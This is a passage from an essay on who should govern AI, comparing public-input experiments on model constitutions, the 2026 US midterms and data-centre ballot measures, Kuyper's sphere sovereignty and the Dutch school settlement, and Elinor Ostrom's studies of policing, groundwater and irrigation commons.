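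The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add statements of their own. The researchers then kept the statements with the widest support until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.

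About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also reflected the political opinions of every group of Americans slightly less well than the other model, probably because it refused more often to give an opinion, which seems consistent with the public's request for an impartial chatbot.

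The researchers had a good deal of control over the agenda. They wrote the 21 starting statements, basing seven on Anthropic's own principles, and removed statements they thought training could not implement, including one that the AI should report illegal activity. Huang and colleagues think the starting statements made little difference, since 275 statements remained after moderation. But they had already decided that the public would discuss a chatbot's behaviour, and nobody could vote on whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one. The result did not bind Anthropic, though the company later chose to add a principle on disability from the experiment to Claude 3's constitution.

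OpenAI tried a different method in 2025. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and about 1,000 people in 19 countries helped to test whether the public agreed with it. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

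The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. The model that did the ranking had learned from human preference data, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. OpenAI also turned the participants' answers into proposed changes without checking with them that it had understood correctly. Its staff then decided internally which changes to adopt, postpone or reject, and changes to the most basic rules were the least likely to pass. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that such feedback helps "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but the participants could not overrule the company on anything, which makes the process closer to market research.

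Taiwan's government has gone somewhat further. In March 2024 its Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and picked about 450 volunteers to reflect the population. They met online in groups of about ten to discuss false and fraudulent content, including advertisements made with AI. Most of them wanted large platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements, and in July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with a similar requirement. The ministry chose the subject, and the assembly had no legal power. Taiwan was already worried about online fraud, so it is hard to tell how much the assembly influenced the law. But it advised a government that could impose a rule on every platform, including those that opposed it.

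### The midterm elections of November 2026

Unlike these experiments, the US midterm elections could remove people from office. Democrats won at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues write that voters seem to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI, citing an NBC News exit poll.

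*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in that poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Asked about a new data centre in their own community, 76% said they would oppose it. Accounts of the first question differ, as Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it covered AI and data centres together. Either way, the combined 56% shows that the subject mattered to voters, but not what they wanted Congress to do. Someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about losing control of superintelligence could have given the same answer.

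Voters could also name as many major factors as they liked. In exit polls reported by CBS News (2026), about nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living. When voters had to choose a single issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. About six in ten said Donald Trump was a factor in their vote for the House. Voters who backed a winning candidate were therefore supporting a bundle of positions, and nobody can tell from the result how much of that support was for the candidate's position on AI.

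The election settled who would run the committees of Congress and who could summon technology executives to testify. It also led Democrats to rework a federal bill on frontier AI, but they had not agreed on how to handle the subject. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders opposed a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Rousseau would have seen this as officials putting the interests of their own body before the public's.

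Local ballot measures produced a much clearer result. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals. Many of the measures were narrow. Several applied only to sites above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts, or lasted only for a set period, such as 180 days, and some were purely advisory.

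Citizens had more control over the agenda here than in the company experiments. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claimed that the industry and its allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group had an interest in making this claim, but if it is even roughly correct, the extra spending achieved very little. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, likewise found that pro-AI political action committees struggled to turn their spending into victories.

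These measures fit Rousseau's requirements fairly well. A limit of 25 megawatts is a general rule, and the people who vote for it will live with the result. But the measures regulate only the buildings that AI runs in. A developer that cannot build in one town can try another, or rent computing power from an existing data centre. State law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review suggests that owners of existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they will face less new competition.

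None of these local measures dealt with whether a company should train or release a particular kind of model. Congress could set rules on that, but most voters cannot change its members again until November 2028. Rousseau mocked the English for thinking they were free when, he thought, they were free only during parliamentary elections. With AI, the long gap between elections is also a practical problem. Voters could have approved a rule for cases like Fable 5 beforehand or punished the government afterwards, but they could hardly have made the decision themselves within three days.

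### Minorities and unelected overseers

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal study of how developers instil values in AI, raises the classic objection to majority rule against the 2023 experiment, that minorities are left unprotected because principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone. The objection is only partly fair, because Huang and colleagues sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.27. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each.

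This method gave the smaller group something close to a veto, so it was closer to Rousseau's rule for grave matters than to simple majority rule. But it protects a minority only if that minority forms one of the groups. For example, blind people might object strongly to a principle that everyone else likes, and if their votes on other matters were spread across both groups, the method would not detect their objection.

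Who gets to vote can matter as much as how the votes are counted. Mother Jones reports that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents have long fought pollution from warehouses and trucks, nearly 80% of voters supported restrictions on data centres. In a national vote, people who want cheaper AI and live nowhere near a data centre could easily outvote these residents. But a town voting alone can refuse a project that would benefit people elsewhere.

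Rousseau argues that when a law binds everyone, nobody has a reason to make it harsh for others. But a law can treat everyone the same and still burden some people much more than others. A rule requiring AI systems to refuse all medical questions, for example, would apply to rich and poor alike but do the most harm to people who cannot afford a doctor.

Defenders of majority rule can reply that the alternatives have no mandate. Voters did not choose the OpenAI staff who decided which public suggestions to keep, or the external auditors whom developers hire. This is a strong argument against leaving such decisions to companies, but a weaker one against a regulator created by an elected legislature. Voters can trace that regulator's authority to people they chose, and a later legislature can abolish it. Rousseau himself allowed for officials of this kind.

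However, an overseer whom the majority can dismiss at will is in a weak position to protect anyone from that majority. Judges with secure posts and professional bodies that choose their own members can do this better because they do not depend on winning the next vote. Rousseau could not give such bodies the final say without placing them above the people. Abraham Kuyper, a Dutch theologian and prime minister, later denied that such bodies' authority came from the people.

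## Kuyper, the Dutch school settlement and AI

Abraham Kuyper (1837–1920) was a Calvinist minister who founded a political party and a university, and led the Dutch government from 1901 to 1905. He agreed with Rousseau that supreme power should not belong to a ruler, but he did not think it should belong to the people either. He proposed sphere sovereignty, the doctrine that family, church, science and business each have their own authority, which the state must respect because it did not grant it.

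### Where a sphere gets its authority

In *Sphere Sovereignty*, his 1880 address opening the Free University in Amsterdam, Kuyper defined sovereignty as authority with the right and duty to break all resistance to its will. He thought full sovereignty belongs only to God, who has given the whole of it to just one human being, Christ. Everyone else is sinful, in his view, so God gives each of them authority to exercise on his behalf over a limited circle of life. A father, a scholar and a magistrate each answer directly to God for different things, and none of them gets authority from another.

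In *Lectures on Calvinism*, which he gave at Princeton in 1898, Kuyper argued that families, science, art and trade would have developed even if people had never sinned, whereas courts, police and armies exist only because people sinned. He compared government to a stick that holds up a weak plant, which still grows from its own root.

In the same lectures, Kuyper rejected popular sovereignty because he thought no person has a natural right to rule another, and a group of people cannot create such a right by contract. He argued that an agreement among distant ancestors cannot bind people now, and that a majority has no better claim to rule, since the minority has often been right. His argument about ancestors is unfair to Rousseau, who thought a people could change any law it had made. His argument about majorities is stronger, because Rousseau did think the losing side in a proper vote was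 mistaken.

Kuyper also rejected state sovereignty, which he blamed on German philosophers who saw the state as a higher being with a will of its own. On their theory, whatever the law requires is right because it is the law, and the opposite would be right if the law changed. A citizen whom the law wrongs therefore has nothing else to appeal to. Kuyper still considered it best for a people to elect its own officials where it could. Voters can choose an education minister, for example, but the election gives the minister no authority over what is true in chemistry or theology.

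### The state's three duties

Kuyper gives the state three duties towards the other spheres. It must make them respect each other's boundaries when they clash, defend weak individuals within a sphere against abuse by its other members, and compel everybody to bear the personal and financial burdens of holding the state together, such as military service and taxes.

These duties justify a good deal of government. The state may take a child away from a violent father or stop an employer from cheating his workers, but it may not run the family or the business. Kuyper also gives government alone the sword, to punish criminals, fight foreign enemies and put down rebellion.

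Kuyper adds that the magistrate may not decide alone when to step in. The law must set out the rights of each side, and citizens must keep control of government spending. In his own day he expected parliament to defend the spheres. He would also have welcomed giving organisations such as unions and trade bodies their own votes alongside those of individuals.

Kuyper did not always draw the boundaries between spheres well. In his 1880 address, he listed the protest against compulsory vaccination of children among his movement's struggles for sphere sovereignty. But infections spread between households, so a family that refuses a vaccine is deciding partly for its neighbours. A developer that decides how much risk to take with a model is also deciding partly for others, including people who work in other companies or in hospitals that never bought anything from the developer.

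### What a secular reader can keep

Kuyper's account of where authority comes from depends on his theology. If God did not create the spheres, their boundaries need not be the ones a Dutch Calvinist would have drawn. Kuyper put a father in charge of the family, for instance, and cited the fifth commandment. The doctrine may depend less on Calvinism in particular than on theology in general. *New Research on Groen van Prinsterer and the idea of Sphere Sovereignty* (2021) traces the idea through Guillaume Groen van Prinsterer, the politician Kuyper credited with the phrase, to the German thinkers Franz von Baader and Friedrich Julius Stahl, whose ideas were not Calvinist. But both were religious writers, so this history does not make the doctrine secular.

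A secular reader can keep the observation that people in different kinds of work judge by different standards. A diagnosis is correct if it fits the patient's illness, whatever a minister or shareholder orders. The American philosopher Michael Walzer made a related argument without theology in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), objecting to people using advantages from one part of life, such as wealth, to get their way in another, such as a court. A secular reader can also share Kuyper's distrust of concentrated power, since expecting officials to make mistakes and serve their own interests doesn't require a doctrine of sin.

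The secular version loses certainty about the boundaries. Its defenders have to argue for each boundary by pointing to what goes wrong without it, and accept that a new technology may move it.

### Althusius and Catholic subsidiarity

Johannes Althusius, a German jurist of the early seventeenth century, also wanted to divide authority among many bodies. In his system, families form guilds, families and guilds form cities, cities form provinces, and provinces form a commonwealth. Each body exists because smaller ones agreed to it, and its officials act for them. Kuyper's spheres are kinds of activity rather than layers, and their authority comes from God, not from their members.

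Catholic subsidiarity also assumes layers of authority, in which a higher body may take over a task when a lower one fails at it. Kuyper would let the state correct a failing school or hospital, but teaching and medicine would not become the state's work even if the state could do them better.

Suppose a hospital is bad at testing the AI tools it buys. Under subsidiarity, the health ministry could take over the testing. Althusius would have hospitals agree to set up a joint testing body that answers to them. Kuyper would let the state force the hospital to protect its patients, and stop the supplier from dictating how doctors use the tool, but he would leave medical judgement to doctors. The differences can be smaller in practice. When Dutch Protestant and Catholic parties merged in the twentieth century, they treated sphere sovereignty and subsidiarity as much the same thing.

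### The Dutch school settlement of 1917

The schools question was the main practical test of Kuyper's doctrine. The constitution of 1848 let Dutch citizens found private schools under state supervision, but the state paid only for public ones, which taught no particular creed. An act of 1878 raised the standards for buildings and teachers. Private schools had to meet them without public money, so religious parents paid fees for their own schools on top of taxes for the public ones. More than 300,000 Protestants petitioned the king not to sign the act, but he signed it.

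Kuyper gave his address two years later and argued that the public school threatened the authority of parents and teachers. According to Christ Over All's *A Primer on Kuyper's Politics*, he sought equal funding and status for Reformed, Catholic, Jewish and secular schools. Religious schools got their first subsidies in 1889. The full settlement came at the end of 1917, when Kuyper was 80 and no longer in charge. The religious parties wanted equal funding, while liberals and socialists wanted every man to have the vote. They put both into the constitution together, along with proportional representation.

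Since then, private primary schools that meet the legal conditions have received public money at the same rate as public schools. The state kept the power to set standards, inspect schools, check teachers' qualifications and fix the budget. It gave up choosing a school's religion or philosophy, and left private schools largely free to choose their own teachers and books. About two-thirds of Dutch primary pupils now attend these private schools.

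The school's board therefore decides how to teach, and parliament can overrule it only through general standards that respect the school's outlook. Inspectors can see what happens in the classroom. The ministry can cut off funding, but children may have spent years in a bad school by then. The board answers to the ministry for its spending and to parents, who can take their children elsewhere.

Equal funding also addressed a worry Kuyper had raised in 1880, that money gives the payer power over the recipient. A minister who could choose which schools to fund would soon have influenced what they taught. A rate fixed by law gave ministers much less room to do this, though a school still could not refuse the state's conditions and keep the subsidy.

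The settlement also strengthened a division of society that Kuyper had encouraged. Catholics, Protestants, socialists and, more loosely, liberals each had their own newspapers, unions, broadcasters and often hospitals. The Dutch called these blocs pillars. The pillars gave minorities control over their own institutions, and their leaders bargained with each other in parliament. But many people could grow up, work and retire with little contact outside their own pillar, until the system weakened in the 1960s.

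A sphere is a kind of activity, such as education, while a pillar is a community with a shared outlook that runs its own schools, newspapers and hospitals. In principle, a country where everyone had the same religion could have separate spheres without any pillars.

### Is an AI developer a sphere?

The consequences of Kuyper's three duties depend on whether a frontier developer counts as a sphere of its own, as one firm within the sphere of business, or as a power that has entered other spheres.

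| View of the developer | Settling boundaries | Protecting the weak | Sharing burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sphere of its own | The state leaves training decisions to the developer and polices only its clashes with other spheres | The state protects the developer's own staff, for example when they report dangers | The developer pays ordinary taxes |
| A firm within business | The state settles clashes between business and, say, families or science | The state also protects customers, smaller competitors and workers whom AI replaces | The state can charge the industry for inspections or retraining |
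| A power inside other spheres | The state makes sure that doctors, teachers and editors can refuse or replace a model | The state also protects patients, pupils and readers, who never chose the developer | The state may have to help hospitals and schools pay for an alternative |

Kuyper thought a university should have the last word on its own scholarship. He also wanted it to be free of market influence as well as state and church control, according to van Woudenberg in *Kuyper—Advocate for Academic Freedom*. A developer might claim to be a sphere by comparing itself with the Free University, but a frontier developer sells its models and needs huge sums from investors. Its researchers may deserve the protection Kuyper gave to science when they publish an awkward finding, but that would protect them against their employer too.

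Kuyper names business as a sphere, so treating the developer as a firm within it is more natural. This works well enough for decisions about hiring and prices, but less well once other people's work depends on the firm's models. If a school uses a chatbot to mark essays, the way the developer trained it partly determines what counts as a good essay, and the teacher may never notice. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, any clinic or school that relied on it had no say in the decision. Rogobete applies the doctrine this way in *Abraham Kuyper's Theology of Work & Technology* and warns against letting AI overreach into other spheres, for example by automating political decisions that need a responsible human.

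A company that acts as an ordinary firm when it sets its prices can intrude on a hospital's authority when its model changes how the hospital treats patients. The state should therefore look at the particular decision before it asks which duty applies. For the hospital, a useful test is whether doctors can check what the model does, overrule it and switch to another one at a reasonable cost. If they cannot, the developer has some of the doctors' authority, regardless of the contract's terms.

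A Dutch-style settlement for AI might let each school choose its own system and give every school the same public money for it, subject to common safety standards. In 1917, a group of parents could found a school with a building and a few teachers, but hardly any church or union could pay to train a frontier model. A Catholic AI tutor and a secular one might well be the same American model with different instructions. The communities would control how the tutor talked about religion, while the developer kept control of nearly everything else.

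Kuyper would have had little difficulty deciding what to do about a model that helps criminals attack a power station, because protecting people from violence is the government's own job. The government could ban such a model without invading the sphere of business, just as it can ban selling explosives to gangs.

### What religious writers want from AI governance

Kuyperian writers on AI have mostly discussed work. Canopy Forum's *Thou Shalt Not Kill* draws on Kuyper's complaint in 1891 that employers treated workers as machines of flesh, to be scrapped when they wore out. Kuyper argued that a country with a legal code for commerce also needed one for labour, and that workers had to be free to organise. The essay concludes that governments may regulate AI to protect workers. But Kuyper also wanted the state to keep material aid to a minimum, so the essay is sceptical of a universal basic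 income as the main answer to job losses.

Pope Leo XIV puts more weight on public support. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is dated 15 May, 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the founding text of modern Catholic social teaching. Hoffman (2026), in *Moral Leadership in a Time of Great Need*, reads it as a call for a stronger social safety net and stronger governance of AI. An earlier Vatican document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, invoked subsidiarity and called for several levels of society to share regulatory decisions, according to *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary that shares the encyclical's title. This proposal is polycentric, but it leaves open which level could stop a release. The philosopher Mathias Risse finds a similar gap in the encyclical, whose principles he thinks go further than its analysis of institutions.

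Gong (2026), a leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, said in Athens that markets and governments cannot ultimately settle how people find and live by the truth, and Kuyper would have agreed. This is a good reason not to have a government ministry approve a chatbot's answers about God, though someone at the developer will still have to decide how the chatbot gives those answers.

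*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) contains the most detailed legal proposal. They argue that when a state uses AI to award benefits or judge immigration claims, it is ruling people and needs their authority to do so. They build on three ideas from early Calvinist political thought. "Covenant" means that the people, through law and their representatives, must authorise the system. "Consociation" means that communities such as Native American tribes, towns and tenant councils can accept or reject AI within their own domains. "Resistance" means that individuals can lawfully refuse a system that intrudes on their conscience, and can do so once there is a credible threat, before any harm occurs.

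Mei and Broyde find support in American law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had to give people a hearing before ending their welfare payments, because a hearing afterwards came too late. Mei and Broyde want the same for decisions by algorithm. They concede that American law recognises no right of resistance in the old Calvinist sense.

The proposal owes more to Althusius than to Kuyper because it makes the consent of the governed the source of authority. It also deals mainly with governments that use AI. A tenant council could refuse software that screens applicants for flats, but that power would not protect it from a cyberattack by someone else's model. To prevent such an attack, someone must be able to stop the developer from releasing the model.

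### Who draws the boundaries?

If the state decides where science ends and business begins, it seems to be the real sovereign. Hobbes would have said so, and Kuyper came close to admitting it. He called the state the "sphere of spheres" and accepted that only its laws can fix the boundaries between the others. He also admitted that no earthly power above the state can force it to be just, and compared it to a cooper who tightens the iron band round a barrel for as long as the staves give way. He relied on citizens having the moral strength to resist the state, which is little help to a small group that the majority dislikes.

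Constitutions offer a better reply because they can give the decision about a boundary to a body that does not gain from moving it. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten to withdraw existing Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the programme. It called the threat "a gun to the head". The ruling limited Congress without giving the judges any power to run Medicaid.

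Courts have applied similar reasoning to bodies that are not states. In *Hosanna-Tabor* (2012), a teacher at a Lutheran school claimed that it had dismissed her because of a disability. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out her case because churches may choose their own ministers. The outcome depended on whether she counted as a minister. Once the Court decided that she did, it did not judge whether the school had treated her fairly.

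It also shows that Kuyper's duties can conflict, since the court respected the church's boundary and so left a weaker person inside it without a remedy. *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), which Mei and Broyde cite in favour of tribal authority, had a similar result. The tribe refused membership to the children of women who married outside it but accepted the children of men who did, and the court held that federal law did not let judges overturn the rule. The Ezra Institute (2026), a Christian campaign group, makes the opposite complaint about schools, arguing that inspectors who say they are protecting children have gone beyond the state's sphere. Even in a well-designed constitution, whoever decides which duty comes first has considerable power.

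That power is still narrower than Hobbes's sovereignty. An American court has no army and almost no budget of its own, and it has to wait for somebody to bring a case. Politicians can appoint different judges or amend the constitution. The Dutch settlement relied for its protection on a difficult amendment procedure and on proportional representation, under which no single party has won a majority. It did not depend on courts, because the Dutch constitution has long barred them from striking down acts of parliament.

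The order against Fable 5 had much weaker safeguards of this kind. The Commerce Department decided that export controls covered the model, judged the danger and then set the terms for lifting the controls. The dispute ended in a bargain rather than a ruling. Kuyper would probably have allowed the government to act against a dangerous model, but he would have objected to one office making all three decisions.

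### The doctrine in South Africa

Some Afrikaner Calvinists used sphere sovereignty to defend apartheid, the system of racial separation that South Africa's white government built after 1948. The philosopher H. G. Stoker and others treated the *volk*, or people, as a sphere with its own God-given calling. If each people is a sphere, separate schools and territories can look like respect for the boundaries between spheres instead of domination.

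Kuyper left some material for this argument. He taught that God had created the nations, and he told his Princeton audience that the peoples of southern Africa were unfit even for a government like Russia's, which he ranked below constitutional government. Extending sphere sovereignty from kinds of activity to peoples does not have to be racist. *The Jurisprudential Legacy of Abraham Kuyper and Leo XIII* (Van der Vyver, 2002) connects sphere sovereignty with the right of peoples to govern themselves. But in South Africa the government assigned each person to a people and used that classification to decide where the person could live.

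The case against the apartheid reading is stronger. When Kuyper listed the social spheres at Princeton, he named gifted individuals, bodies such as universities and guilds, families, and towns, but not races. Apartheid also violated the boundaries he did draw. The government intruded on the family in 1949 by banning marriages between white people and others, and in 1953 it began taking Black education away from the mission schools that had provided most of it. In 1982 the World Alliance of Reformed Churches declared the theological defence of apartheid a heresy and elected as its president Allan Boesak, a Black South African minister who quoted Kuyper against the system.

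Apartheid did not follow from sphere sovereignty, but the doctrine was easy to misuse to justify it, because it has no agreed test for what counts as a sphere and gives people no right to refuse the group others assign them to. Black South Africans could not choose their racial classification the way Dutch parents could choose a Catholic or a public school.

South Africa's constitution did not protect the boundary either. It required a two-thirds majority of both houses of parliament, sitting together, to remove Coloured men in the Cape from the common voters' roll. ("Coloured" was the official term for people of mixed ancestry.) In 1951 parliament passed a law to remove them without that majority, and the appeal court struck it down. The government then enlarged the Senate, filled it with supporters and passed the measure by the required margin in 1956. Kuyper had relied on a parliament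 that represented every part of society, but most of the people these laws confined could not vote for the parliament that passed them.

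## The Ostroms' studies of police, water and shared resources

Kuyper thought authority should be divided because God had divided it. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, married American political scientists at Indiana University, wanted to find out whether dividing authority works. They and their colleagues surveyed residents about their police, followed lawsuits over groundwater and collected histories of irrigation canals. Elinor Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources, which people who recommend polycentric governance for AI often cite.

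### Police forces in and around Indianapolis

Around 1970, reformers wanted to merge small American police departments into large ones, expecting better service at lower cost. Elinor Ostrom's team tested this idea in three towns on the edge of Indianapolis. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) reports that each town had 12,000 to 16,000 residents and 18 to 25 police officers. Each town bordered a neighbourhood with similar housing and residents that was policed by the Indianapolis force, which had more than 1,100 officers. All six areas were white and middle class. The team surveyed residents because police departments record crime in different ways and may change their records once someone uses them to judge performance.

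The city force did no better than the small ones on any measure. People in the city neighbourhoods were more often victims of crime, got help from the police less often, waited longer for it and rated their police lower. The results on cost were less clear. Indianapolis spent $21.33 per resident on police across the whole city, but the researchers estimated that only $10.72 per resident was spent in the three neighbourhoods. The towns spent $12.76, so their better service may partly reflect higher spending.

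Colleagues found much the same in Grand Rapids and Nashville. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker compared Chicago's police with those of two small, poor Black villages. According to Whitaker and colleagues, Chicago spent about 14 times as much on police per resident as the villages did, but people in similar city neighbourhoods reported no better experiences and rated their police somewhat lower.

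A larger study of 44 neighbourhoods around St. Louis produced more mixed results. The table shows the share of neighbourhoods that did better than the average on four of the measures.

| Measure | 10 officers or fewer | 11 to 76 officers | 436 or 2,200 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
| More residents helped by police | 33% | 67% | 36% |
| More residents who say police respond very rapidly | 33% | 79% | 9% |
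| Fewer residents who know someone police mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |

Medium-sized forces were best at helping people and responding quickly, while large forces had the least mistreatment. The smallest forces covered only nine neighbourhoods, so one or two unusual places could have changed their figures a good deal.

These studies compare small police forces with large ones, which is not quite the same as comparing many authorities with one. When the researchers reanalysed a national survey, areas with more police jurisdictions per 100,000 people did better, but the results for the total number of jurisdictions gave some support for merging them. Later research on 80 metropolitan areas found that many separate forces could patrol efficiently while a few larger bodies ran radio systems and crime laboratories. This is better evidence for polycentric governance because it suggests that different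 tasks need authorities of different sizes.

A small force can still treat its residents badly. Peter Levine gives the example of Ferguson, Missouri, where white officials dominated the government and police of a mostly Black city when an officer killed Michael Brown in 2014. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) argues that community policing, which the Indiana studies had seemed to support, spread widely but generally proved ineffective. It attributes this failure to how federal, state and local agencies affected each other's incentives. A neighbourhood force may become less accountable to its residents once it depends on federal money.

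### Groundwater in southern California

Elinor Ostrom studied groundwater before she studied policing. *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* (Blomquist and Ostrom, 1985) quotes a contemporary account of the struggle to supply water to 250,000 people in 82,000 homes in West Basin, near Los Angeles. Cities and companies pumped water from the same underground basin. Any user who pumped less left more for the others, so users kept pumping until the water level fell and seawater began to seep in.

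In the nearby Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena sued the other main users in 1937. The court asked state engineers to measure the basin, and they found that users were taking more water than nature replaced. After seeing these figures, nearly all the users agreed to cut their pumping by the same proportion. A judge made the agreement binding in 1944, and an official called a watermaster then checked how much each user pumped. West Basin went through a similar process between 1945 and 1961.

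In a passage quoted by Inkstain's *Losing the groundwater pumping race to the bottom* (2014), Elinor Ostrom writes that users took their first steps "in the shadow of a court order" but set their own limits. Aladjem and Sunding (2019) also stress the role of lawsuits, and note that local markets in water rights developed only once the new institutions existed. This does not fit Hobbes's theory, since no sovereign decided how much each city could pump. But it does not show that users can manage without the state, because they relied on state engineers for facts they could all accept and on a judge to enforce the deal.

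The famous basins are also a small sample. *Choosing Remedies for the Common Pool* (Ayres, Edwards and Libecap, 2016) examines 430 groundwater basins in California. Courts had settled groundwater rights in only about 22 cases by the time the state began to regulate groundwater. In 2014 California passed a law requiring local agencies in the more important basins to organise and plan, which suggests that most had not done enough on their own.

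### Valencia's water court

Farmers around the Spanish city of Valencia have shared the River Turia for centuries. In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) describes how they use its eight main canals when water is low. Farmers along a side channel irrigate in a fixed order, starting at the top. Each takes the water his crops need without wasting any, and then the next farmer opens his gate. Anyone who is not ready misses his turn, so the next farmer in line waits beside the canal, where he can easily see if the one before him is cheating.

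Every two or three years, the farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal himself. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals meet as a water court outside the cathedral. They question the people in a dispute, without lawyers, and decide at once. The syndic whose canal is involved sits out, and the others apply that canal's rules. Afterwards, the syndics can meet as a committee to decide when all seven canals should switch to low-water rules.

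A farmer decides how much water to take in his turn, but the syndic or the court can overrule him. His neighbours and the canal guards can see what he does, and the syndic can reallocate the water immediately. The syndic answers to the court each week and to the farmers at the next election.

Records of fines survive from Castellón, a similar system nearby. Officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, about a third of them after complaints from other farmers. Elinor Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 farmers each had 25 chances a year to steal water. The records show about 200 thefts, or 0.8% of those 25,000 chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts for every one they caught, farmers took only about 3% of their chances to steal.

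Historians have challenged Elinor Ostrom's account of who ran the canals. *Not only peasants* (2017) rejects the idea that Valencia's irrigation communities were self-governing peasant groups that stayed the same for centuries. In 1493, for example, all three deputies of the Favara canal were knights and lords, and medieval law made town governments responsible for the canal officials' work. Samuel Garrido points out that Ostrom relied on earlier works that presented the communities as democratic. *Water as a Collective Responsibility* (2024) quotes UNESCO repeating this view when it added the court to its heritage list in 2009. The historians' objections make Valencia a weaker example of ordinary users governing themselves, but they do not affect Ostrom's explanation of why cheating was easy to spot.

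### Eight design principles

Elinor Ostrom compared these canals with Swiss and Japanese mountain commons and with irrigation groups in the Philippines. Their detailed rules differed too much to explain why they had all lasted, so she looked for more general features they shared. She found seven, plus an eighth in the larger systems.

| Design principle | What it requires | Concerns nested authority? |
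|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it | No |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Limits on use suit the place and match what each user contributes | No |
| 3. Collective choice | Most people bound by the everyday rules can help change them | No |
| 4. Monitoring | The monitors are users or answer to them | No |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start low and rise with the seriousness of the offence | No |
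| 6. Conflict resolution | Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | No |
| 7. Right to organise | Outside governments let users make their own rules | Yes |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Several layers of organisation share the work | Yes |

Elinor Ostrom called her list of principles speculative and did not claim that a system needed every principle to survive. Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed more than 100 studies, about two-thirds of which supported the principles. The police research is not part of this evidence, and *Community policing on American Indian reservations* (2022) notes that the early police studies did not set out any such principles.

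The principles partly answer Hobbes, who thought agreements without force were worthless. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Elinor Ostrom reports that some people will follow burdensome rules as long as they believe most others are doing so, and will accept a loss themselves to punish those who don't. In laboratory experiments, people overused a shared resource when they could not communicate, but did much better when they could talk face to face. However, the villagers she studied expected their grandchildren to farm the same land. None of the groups had large differences in wealth, skill or knowledge either, whereas AI developers and the people their models affect differ enormously in all three.

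### Acting on climate without a global treaty

In 2010 Elinor Ostrom applied her ideas to climate change, arguing that cities, regions and countries should act in parallel without waiting for an enforceable global treaty. The usual view was that only such a treaty could work, because each country benefits when others cut emissions. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* summarises her reasons: more places would try different methods, everyone could learn from the results, and the people making promises would answer to voters who could check whether they kept them.

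Local action on climate change can also bring local benefits. A family that insulates its house pays less for heating, and a city with less traffic has cleaner air. But Elinor Ostrom accepted that polluters could move to places with weaker rules and that some governments would leave the work to others.

The argument applies well to hospitals, because a hospital that tests its AI tools makes care safer for its own patients whatever other hospitals do. It applies less well to a developer that delays a dangerous model, because the developer alone bears the losses from the delay. Trial and error is also riskier with AI. A city can drop a failed climate policy after a few years, but one bad decision to release a model could do serious harm before anyone learns from it.

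### Which principles carry over to AI?

Frontier developers are easy to list, but it is hard to draw a clear boundary around the people their models affect. Fishers who overfish their own waters lose their livelihood, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on people other than its developers. A group of developers could therefore follow all eight principles and still agree on rules that suit its members and endanger everyone else.

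Rules about how people use AI can fit local conditions, since a hospital and a newspaper need different rules for the same chatbot. But the second principle also requires users to contribute in proportion to what they gain. In Spain, the farmers who received the most water paid the most towards guards and repairs. Developers would meet this condition only if those earning the most from risky models also paid the most for inspections and damage.

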